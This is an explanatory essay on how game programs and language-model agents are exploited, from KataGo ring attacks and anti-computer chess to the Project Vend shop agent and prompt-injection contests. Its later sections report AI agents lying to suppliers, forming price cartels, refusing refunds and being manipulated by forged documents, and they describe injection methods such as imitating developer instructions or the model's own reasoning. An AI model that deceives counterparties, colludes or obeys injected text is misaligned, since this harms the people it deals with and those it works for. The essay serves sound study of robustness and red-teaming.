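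The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No rating would describe the adversary, because if a higher rating always meant a better chance of winning, the adversary would need a rating higher than its own. Circular results like these are called non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors.

There is good evidence that the adversary is weak. A novice who co-wrote the paper beat it by 36.5 points and then by 65.5. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. They had therefore not just found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player, and the adversary wins only by exploiting KataGo.

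Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players improve. This may well be true among strong players, but it doesn't protect a program from a generally weak opponent whose strategy exploits a flaw in that program.

### Humans learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who also co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

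The ring attack also works on other programs. With no further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Humans did much better, presumably because they could adapt the idea to each opponent. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 steps per move, and other people used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so nobody outside Tencent, its developer, could have trained against its network directly. An attacker can therefore work out a method on a public system and use it on a private one.

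Another team found something similar at about the same time. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, and the opponent won 65% of games when the replica searched 800 steps per move.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. He spent hours choosing positions in which a ring attack was under way, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from them. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

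Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it again won often, using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, continued this work against later networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
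| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that training each attacker took between 6% and 13% as much computing as training KataGo. They put the original attack at 10%, because they think KataGo's training took more computing than Wang and colleagues had assumed. The rising figures at 4,096 steps do not show that KataGo was getting worse, since each attack had a different training history. The attack on the May 2024 network needed much less additional training than the ones before it, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to luck in which ring shape the training found.

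In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. This sacrifice would make sense only if KataGo could capture one in return. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the capture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack works best when KataGo searches little, and its success falls sharply above 1,024 search steps.

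In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the new ring's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 steps, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 steps. But this training did not stop the larger ring, which Tseng and colleagues trained afterwards.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether repairing KataGo enough times would eventually leave no attacks that worked. They started with the June 2022 network and ran nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to keep its ordinary play strong. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each round's adversary at 256 search steps. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained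 against, won 59% of games at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536.

The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final version without using any of the versions in between. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. One used less than 5% as much computing as KataGo and might have improved with more, although its progress had stalled. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before suddenly learning to beat KataGo at high levels of search.

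A person who knows how to beat one kind of ring would almost certainly know how to beat the rest, usually by capturing the small group inside before the opponent captures the ring, but KataGo had to learn each kind separately. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the networks they tested met this standard.

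### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu originally suggested that the network miscounts the empty points next to a ring of stones. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points next to the group, which it does by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could travel all the way round and be added again. The count would then be far too high, and the network would treat the ring as safe.

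The network responds to the ring shape itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was closed in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the fate of every group were the same in both. KataGo often evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few of the network's channels, around its 26th layer, and adversarial training altered the same channels. This shows roughly where in the network the misjudgment occurs, but doesn't explain why it occurs.

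One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods and might therefore learn a local rule that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals.

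The new design did not solve the problem. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps without retraining. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 steps, and Pelrine found this program the easiest of the defended ones to beat by hand. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on a small 11-by-11 board that was winning for black, but the program gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

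Self-play is now the more likely cause. KataGo's developer explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on the forum LessWrong. Rings seldom appear when KataGo plays itself, and they come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and how many empty points each group has. The network gets too few examples to learn them directly, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. An adversary settles on the first variety it finds and leaves the others undiscovered.

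The developer's explanation of the gift attack is similar. The rule against repeating a position almost never affects which move is best, and the shape the adversary sets up is usually harmless. The network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule changes, so it seems to have learned to ignore the rule. Tsiokos's networks likewise learned only an approximation.

If this is right, training a program for longer may not help. Tseng and colleagues tracked the vision transformer and a smaller convolutional program through training, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. An earlier observation by Wang and colleagues may explain this. They found that a very early version of KataGo resisted some attacks better than later versions did, apparently because it made many needless defensive moves, like a human beginner, and some of these happened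 to save the group under attack. A stronger player doesn't spend moves defending a group that looks safe, so it loses more when it has misjudged the group.

### KataGo since 2024

The 56% figure is for a network from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

Training has continued since then. On the KataGo website in June 2025, the developers asked volunteers who lend computing power to install an updated version. In the May 2026 release notes, they described KataGo as "continuing to improve" and invited more volunteers. KaTrain, a program for studying Go, included KataGo version 1.18.1 in its August 2026 release.

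None of this shows how well current networks resist attack. They are probably harder to beat, because Wu had an effective way to fix any attack he knew about. But up to May 2024, every defense Tseng and colleagues tested lost to some newly trained adversary, and rings would remain rare in self-play unless developers kept adding them. Today's networks therefore probably still misjudge some rings, though finding those rings may take more computing.

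### What the attackers had that an AGI's opponents might lack

KataGo's weakness met all five conditions for being useful to an opponent. It existed, people found it, they could trigger it, it decided games, and it survived several attempts to fix it. But some of these conditions held only because the attackers could work in ways that the opponents of a hostile AGI might not be able to.

Many people had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. The adversary needed about a million games to learn the ring attack, which would take a person about 115 years at one game an hour, day and night. The attackers also needed to be able to check at any time what KataGo's network would do.

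A hostile AGI would be unlikely to play a million practice games against its enemies, but its developer would probably have copies of it and could search them for weaknesses in advance. A public system of a similar design might also be enough, as KataGo was for the people who beat FineArt. However, the AGI could have changed since the copy was made, and an attack on one version can work much less well on another. After Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

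KataGo also doesn't learn from one game to the next, so an attacker can keep trying until an attack works. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to carry out one of the later ring attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 steps, and three attempts for the larger ring at 4,096 steps. An AGI that remembered the first attempt might recognize the second. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs in a similar way, by continuing to update them while an adversary is still learning to beat them.

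A Go program has to play whatever game it is given, and a large enough capture decides the result. An AGI could often avoid the kinds of situations it handles badly, but only if it could identify them. There is some reason to doubt that it could, because KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were highest in the games it was about to lose.

Learning to resist the attacks took far less computation than finding them. Over the nine rounds of adversarial training, the adversaries used 5,114 processor-days and KataGo used 282, about one-eighteenth as much. An AGI might not even need retraining, because a person can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few sentences, and an AGI, unlike KataGo, could read the explanation. Humans relying on such a weakness would therefore have to keep it secret until they needed it.

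Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other game programs, such as chess engines, could be much harder to beat this way. But Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. An attacker has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from, the game is purely competitive, and it doesn't force a trade-off between playing well and resisting attack. An AGI would have to deal with far more kinds of input, and its developers could not list them all in advance.

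## Game programs whose weaknesses were mostly closed

Grandmasters once had a good way to play against chess programs, but it stopped winning games long ago. Programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 also lost to humans in public before their developers improved them. Attackers of KataGo, by contrast, found a new way to win after every repair.

### Slow plans in chess

A traditional chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a limited depth. It then scores the positions it reaches with a formula that counts the pieces and adjusts for factors such as the king's safety.

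The computation needed grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. If each position has 35 legal moves, there are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion, possible sequences of ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces this to about 105 million. Even then, each further pair of half-moves multiplies the work by 35. If a plan's benefit appears only after the search stops, the program can miss it unless the formula happens to give weight to some early sign. Computer scientists call this the horizon effect.

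In anti-computer chess, the human exploits the program's weakness by locking the pawns together, which leaves few captures to calculate, and then carrying out a plan that takes dozens of moves.

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, did this on November 16, 2003, in the third game of a four-game match against the program X3D Fritz. Mueller (2003), who annotated the game, considers two of Fritz's early pawn moves mistakes that helped close the position. By move 12, a diagonal chain of white pawns reached deep into Fritz's side of the board. Kasparov won a pawn on move 16, walked his king to safety and slowly prepared to break through.

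Fritz's only good plan was to advance the pawns on the other side of the board, but it moved its pieces aimlessly instead. According to ChessBase, the company behind Fritz, the program's team resigned for it at move 45, when its evaluation still put it only about a pawn and a half behind. In ChessBase's sample continuation, another 16 half-moves pass before White has a pawn that Fritz can't stop from becoming a queen.

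A good human could have played Fritz's side much better. Mueller cites a 1948 game in which Paul Keres reached the same position after 11 moves and won as Black. The Washington Times (2003) compared the two games and concluded that few human players of any strength would have failed as Fritz did.

Yet the match ended in a draw. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* describes how Kasparov also reached a closed position in the second game but lost through a single blunder. Fritz was clearly worse than Kasparov at closed positions, but to beat it he also had to avoid tactical mistakes for the whole game, and Fritz was very good at exploiting those.

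In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in a game with three minutes for each side. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely locked, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead on material but could not break through. A chess game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid a draw, Rybka pushed a pawn, which was a serious error. It was also running out of time and missed a defense that would have held, and Nakamura won in 271 moves.

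Copeland remembers watching masters find such strategies by trial and error, because the program repeated its mistakes from game to game. Often they were only trying to draw. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's account of Nakamura, rated 3300 on an online server, blocking the position and drawing against a computer rated 3600. The standard rating formula gives a player rated 300 points below an opponent an expected score of about 0.15 points per game. Since a draw is worth half a point, Nakamura would gain rating points by drawing just over 30% of their games, even if he lost all the others.

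### Why anti-computer chess stopped winning

Around the same time, according to ChessBase, the grandmaster Vadim Milov played Rybka under several sets of conditions. He played two normal games, both as White, losing one and drawing the other. He won a game in which the position closed early and Rybka made useless delaying moves, but Rybka had started that game without one of its pawns. Rybka was still bad at closed positions, but a strong grandmaster now needed a head start to win by exploiting this weakness.

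Faster computers and better pruning let programs look further ahead, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Kasparov's plan against Fritz took more than 60 half-moves. The other major change was that later programs learned to score positions from huge numbers of games instead of relying only on formulas that people had written. A program trained this way can give a locked position a low score long before its search could find a loss, because similar positions led to losses in training. Closed positions are common in chess, so there are plenty of examples to learn from, unlike with KataGo's rings.

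A new method can bring a different weakness. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which examines selected promising lines instead of every line to a fixed depth, tend to be better at long plans but more likely to miss a short trap. Even so, humans have not kept a lasting advantage in games of this kind. The inventor of Arimaa, a board game played with a chess set, designed it to be difficult for searching programs, but such programs overtook the best humans in 2015.

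Chess programs still had some blind spots after humans stopped beating them. One was the fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the weaker side can hold forever because the stronger side has no way in. A program that counts material may report a large advantage in such a position even though nobody can win it. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* covers a contest between a grandmaster helped by Rybka and a stronger program, and suggests that failing to recognize fortresses was perhaps the computer's only weakness. *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* analyzes a related error, in which some programs gave White an advantage of almost seven pawns in a drawn position because their search ended before Black's last defensive move.

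Modern programs probably still misjudge some fortresses, but this rarely gives a human a win. A program with the better side of a fortress can move its pieces around harmlessly until the game is drawn, which saves the human half a point. To win, the human would have to reach the fortress without losing first, and the program would then have to take a bad risk to avoid the draw, as Rybka did.

### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

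In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time. They can see only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. MaNa then won a live rematch on January 24, 2019.

MaNa kept raiding AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army back to defend, which stopped it from attacking and slowed its economy. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes AlphaStar repeating this mistake until MaNa was strong enough to destroy it. Synced credits the raids to ground units called Stalkers, while some viewers thought the important unit was a warp prism, a flying transport. MaNa also built many Immortals, which were effective against AlphaStar's army of Stalkers.

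MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar than the one that had won in December. The earlier version could observe all visible parts of the map at once, while the new one had to move a camera as humans do. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the new version a prototype with only seven days of training, although DeepMind's internal tests rated it almost as strong as a version without the camera. DeepMind had also used five different agents in the December matches, chosen as a group that would be hard to exploit, so a trick that worked on one might have failed in the next game. MaNa's single win therefore shows that one agent had a serious flaw, but it is little evidence of how often the trick would have worked on others.

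### Training programs to find the flaws

AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then by playing in a league of many agents. Some agents in the January league already had the task of beating one particular rival. In the version that DeepMind published later that year, the league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents trained against themselves and against all kinds of agent from earlier in the league. One of these became the final AlphaStar.
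- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

A main exploiter only has to beat the main agent, not play StarCraft well in general. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) explains that once the exploiter has learned to do this, it joins the pool of opponents, so the main agent has to learn a defense. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the exploiter then goes back to the version trained only to imitate humans, which makes it more likely to find a different strategy next time. The process resembles the attack on KataGo, except that it took place during training and the exploiters' discoveries were immediately used to train the main agent.

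For each of the game's three playable races, the league trained one main agent and three exploiters at the same time, so most of the agents in training existed only to find faults. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this greatly increased the computing power needed.

By October 2019, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* puts it above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It now used a camera and had stricter limits on how fast it could act. The improvement cannot all be due to the exploiters, since DeepMind changed several things at once. The ranking measures results against ordinary opponents, so it does not rule out further flaws. The later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that are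 much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which suggests that the original exploiters missed some.

### The teams that beat OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game usually played by two teams of five, but OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. In August 2017, a professional known as Pajkatt won a game against its program by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the developers added this purchase to the program's training games. Three days later, the program beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail won two of three games against the previous day's version.

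OpenAI then let people at a tournament try to beat the program by any means, and over more than 1,000 games the players found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player lured a crowd of the bot's own computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into a chase around the map. Without the creeps' support, the bot's tower eventually fell. OpenAI expected that it could fix these problems the same way it had fixed the one with the magic wand, but it had moved on to the full five-player game.

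The five-player program, OpenAI Five, lost both its games against professional teams at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. OpenAI mostly responded by training it longer, with eight times as much computation. OpenAI (2019) reports that the new version won 99.9% of games against the old one, though the old one was at a disadvantage because the game had changed since its training. In April 2019, the new version beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

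A few days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public to see whether anyone could exploit it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games over four days. Only 29 teams won any games, and together they won 42. The program's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, sometimes before play properly started. Excluding these, humans won about 1% of the games.

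GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the bot first lost after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat it in 45 minutes. But one team won ten games in a row. If its chance of winning each game had been only 1%, the odds against ten straight wins would have been 100 billion billion to one, so the team had almost certainly found a real weakness.

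According to ONE Esports, the team avoided large battles, which OpenAI Five was extremely good at, and attacked along a different path, a tactic called split-pushing. The players killed the program's creeps before they could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they could destroy it before the program reacted properly.

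OpenAI Five's training probably explains why this worked. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older versions, which had all learned in much the same way, so it would rarely have met teams that consistently refused to fight. OpenAI had tried to broaden the program's experience by randomizing the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, but none of this guaranteed that it would face opponents with a very different strategy.

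Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training would not fix the behaviors programmers had written by hand. He also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that beats ordinary game bots. The ten-game streak is consistent with this, since the team still had to play Dota very well to carry out its plan.

OpenAI never trained the program against these tactics. In an online question-and-answer session, nadipity, a member of the team, relayed a colleague's explanation that the public was playing a frozen copy. Training on the human games would have made little difference anyway, because at that point they amounted to less play than the program generated in about a minute. OpenAI retired the program from competition after the event. It later trained a new version from scratch, which beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of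 games. But the new version also learned by playing itself, so its score does not show whether split-pushing would still work.

### Why some weaknesses close faster

Ordinary improvement can remove a weakness if the situation often arises in training or if more search reveals the problem. Closed positions came up often in chess training, so better programs learned to handle them even without practice against a particular human. The rings that KataGo mishandled came up too rarely in training, and more search didn't reveal the problem reliably enough.

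When ordinary training does not cover a weakness, someone has to add practice against it. This was easy with the magic wand, because the developers knew what had beaten the program and could put the item into its practice games. AlphaStar's exploiters also looked for problems that nobody had noticed yet. They could still miss a strategy that was hard to discover, as the larger rings were for KataGo's earlier attackers.

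People can exploit a weakness only until developers close it. OpenAI beat Sumail three days after losing to Pajkatt, and beat OG about eight months after its defeats at The International. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level nine months after losing to MaNa. In chess, slow plans kept working for years. People might likewise be able to exploit weaknesses in the first AGI that its successors would not have. But developers can also run these contests privately, as DeepMind did in its league, and close many weaknesses before an outside opponent meets the system.

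## Language-model agents that strangers can manipulate

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Such agents are closer to an AGI than any game program, because the same model can write software, read a contract and deal with customers. But people can talk to them, which nobody could do with KataGo. In 2025, office workers and journalists talked a capable model into giving away much of what it was supposed to sell.

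### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives a full account of the office shop that Toner described. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes, email Andon Labs for stock or physical help, and chat on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

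Claudius did some of this well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it launched a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, but it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to produce harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at refusing discounts. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

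Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but not to run a shop. Claudius, the Claude agent running the shop, acknowledged the problem with its discounts when someone explained it, but treated the next customer the same way.

Some of Claudius's failures would have been useless to an opponent. On March 31, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this, so nobody could have triggered it at will.

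### Better tools and new tricks

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business opened in New York and London.

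Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for each one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so a second copy of a model may be a poor safeguard against someone who has learned to fool the first.

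Discounts also fell because employees had grown tired of asking for them and had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on what to call the new boss, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the boss with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive, so the experimenters had to intervene.

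Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash immediately cancelled the deal.

### Journalists against the shopkeeper

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of Claudius. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three-week test. The older version followed its rules while only a few people could message it, and it refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the Journal gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free snacks. When a colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging,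 it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A journalist still had to approve purchases at that stage, so Claudius was not solely responsible for the loss.

The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, resisted for a while. Long then posted a forged company document and forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fraudulent, and Cash demanded that someone else confirm the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision and made everything free again. Both agents had understood the problem and given in anyway, as Claudius had with its discount codes.

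Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the one it sells.

A newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to make it misbehave. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a request that one editor had tried to make look official with a forged letter on hotel letterhead naming senior staff. These refusals don't rule out other weaknesses, because the original Claudius had also refused sensitive orders while giving discounts freely, and nobody at Fortune seems to have spent 140 messages on one idea.

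Vendo had a different weakness. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. The journalists had not planned the overload, but an opponent could easily cause one on purpose.

### From pushover to hard bargainer

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates the same kind of business. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Reliable suppliers can go out of business. Others quote unreasonable prices or switch the terms, and unhappy customers may demand expensive refunds, so a model that agreed to everything would do badly.

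Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows how far models have moved from Claudius's generosity. The cartels in the table formed in a version of the test where several models compete at one location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
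| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them.

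The best models also no longer tend to break down over long runs, as every model did in the 2025 vending simulation. They keep using their tools at a steady rate for the whole simulated year. It is less clear that they can resist a determined person. The simulation has dishonest suppliers but no journalists looking for a trick that works on one particular model.

Too much suspicion can also be a weakness. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine. Fable remembered the paper about the test. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An opponent might be able to exploit a model like this by making real events look staged.

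Success in the simulation may not carry over to real business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models think up businesses and run them for real money. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses had made at most four sales each and were losing money.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Claudius's customers talked to it directly, but an attacker can manipulate an agent without ever contacting it. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that the attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or even the pixels of an image. For example, someone could hide a request for private files in a document and wait for an agent to open it.

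Strangers can manipulate these agents because instructions and data reach a language model as the same kind of text. The model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools bring back, such as the contents of a web page. Labels show where each part begins, but the model has only learned from training to treat the parts differently, and nothing in its design forces it to do so.

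Websites once had a similar problem because they pasted visitors' input into database commands, which let visitors add commands of their own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equally clean fix because they process instructions and documents in the same way.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A user who asks it to install a program, for example, usually wants it to follow the steps on the program's web page. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to do so. Developers can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve risky actions, but this also makes the agent less useful.

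*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published up to April 2026. Chu traces all the attacks on agents' use of tools in these papers to "principal trust inversion", in which an agent gives outside material the trust it should give its principals, the people whose instructions it should follow.

Chu also argues that each feature that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot gives attackers another way to manipulate it. If an agent has long-term memory, an attacker can use a malicious document to plant something there that affects an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment in the survey, attackers planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending the agent queries. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, so fixing that weakness may make later models vulnerable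 to this kind of attack.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long public contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 models. Each of the 44 simulated settings had tools, rules and a target violation, such as revealing another patient's medical records. The attackers did not know which model they were attacking. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts could review appeals.

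The attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. A session could include several attempts, and 12.7% of sessions ended in a violation. An attack can be direct, through chat with the agent, or indirect, through instructions hidden in outside data that the agent reads.

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
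| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All, including adopting a conflicting goal | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were almost nine times as successful as direct ones at causing prohibited actions. The attackers chose their own methods and targets, so this is not a controlled comparison. The difference is still worrying because agents are most useful when they can read outside material and act on it.

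Attacks succeeded least often against Claude models, but every model repeatedly committed every violation that the attackers aimed for. The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per violation, the models committed between 20% and 60% of the violations. With ten attacks per violation, most models committed close to 100%. These rates are higher than in the contest because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked.

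Many successful attacks disguised where their text came from. Some imitated the developer's instructions, and some imitated the model's own reasoning to make it seem that the model had already approved the request. Others announced that a new session had begun under different rules. The models apparently identified the speaker partly by how the text looked, which an attacker can copy.

Attacks often worked on more than one model, as the ring attack did on several Go programs. Attacks that worked on the most robust models were especially likely to work on others. One attack, reused with only the harmful request changed, caused 58% of the violations on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from a different company.

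More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attackers succeeded against them at very different rates. Extra reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Extra search helped KataGo more, but it too remained vulnerable.

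### Signs of change in 2026

The contest's models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so its rates do not apply directly to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude shows some signs of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way to make the model ignore its most important safety rules. But the model's results on Anthropic's standard safety tests were mixed compared with the previous model's.

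Fable 5.1's safeguards send some requests to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, states that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on this fallback. If that's right, the new model itself held up well, but attackers could still break the product through the fallback.

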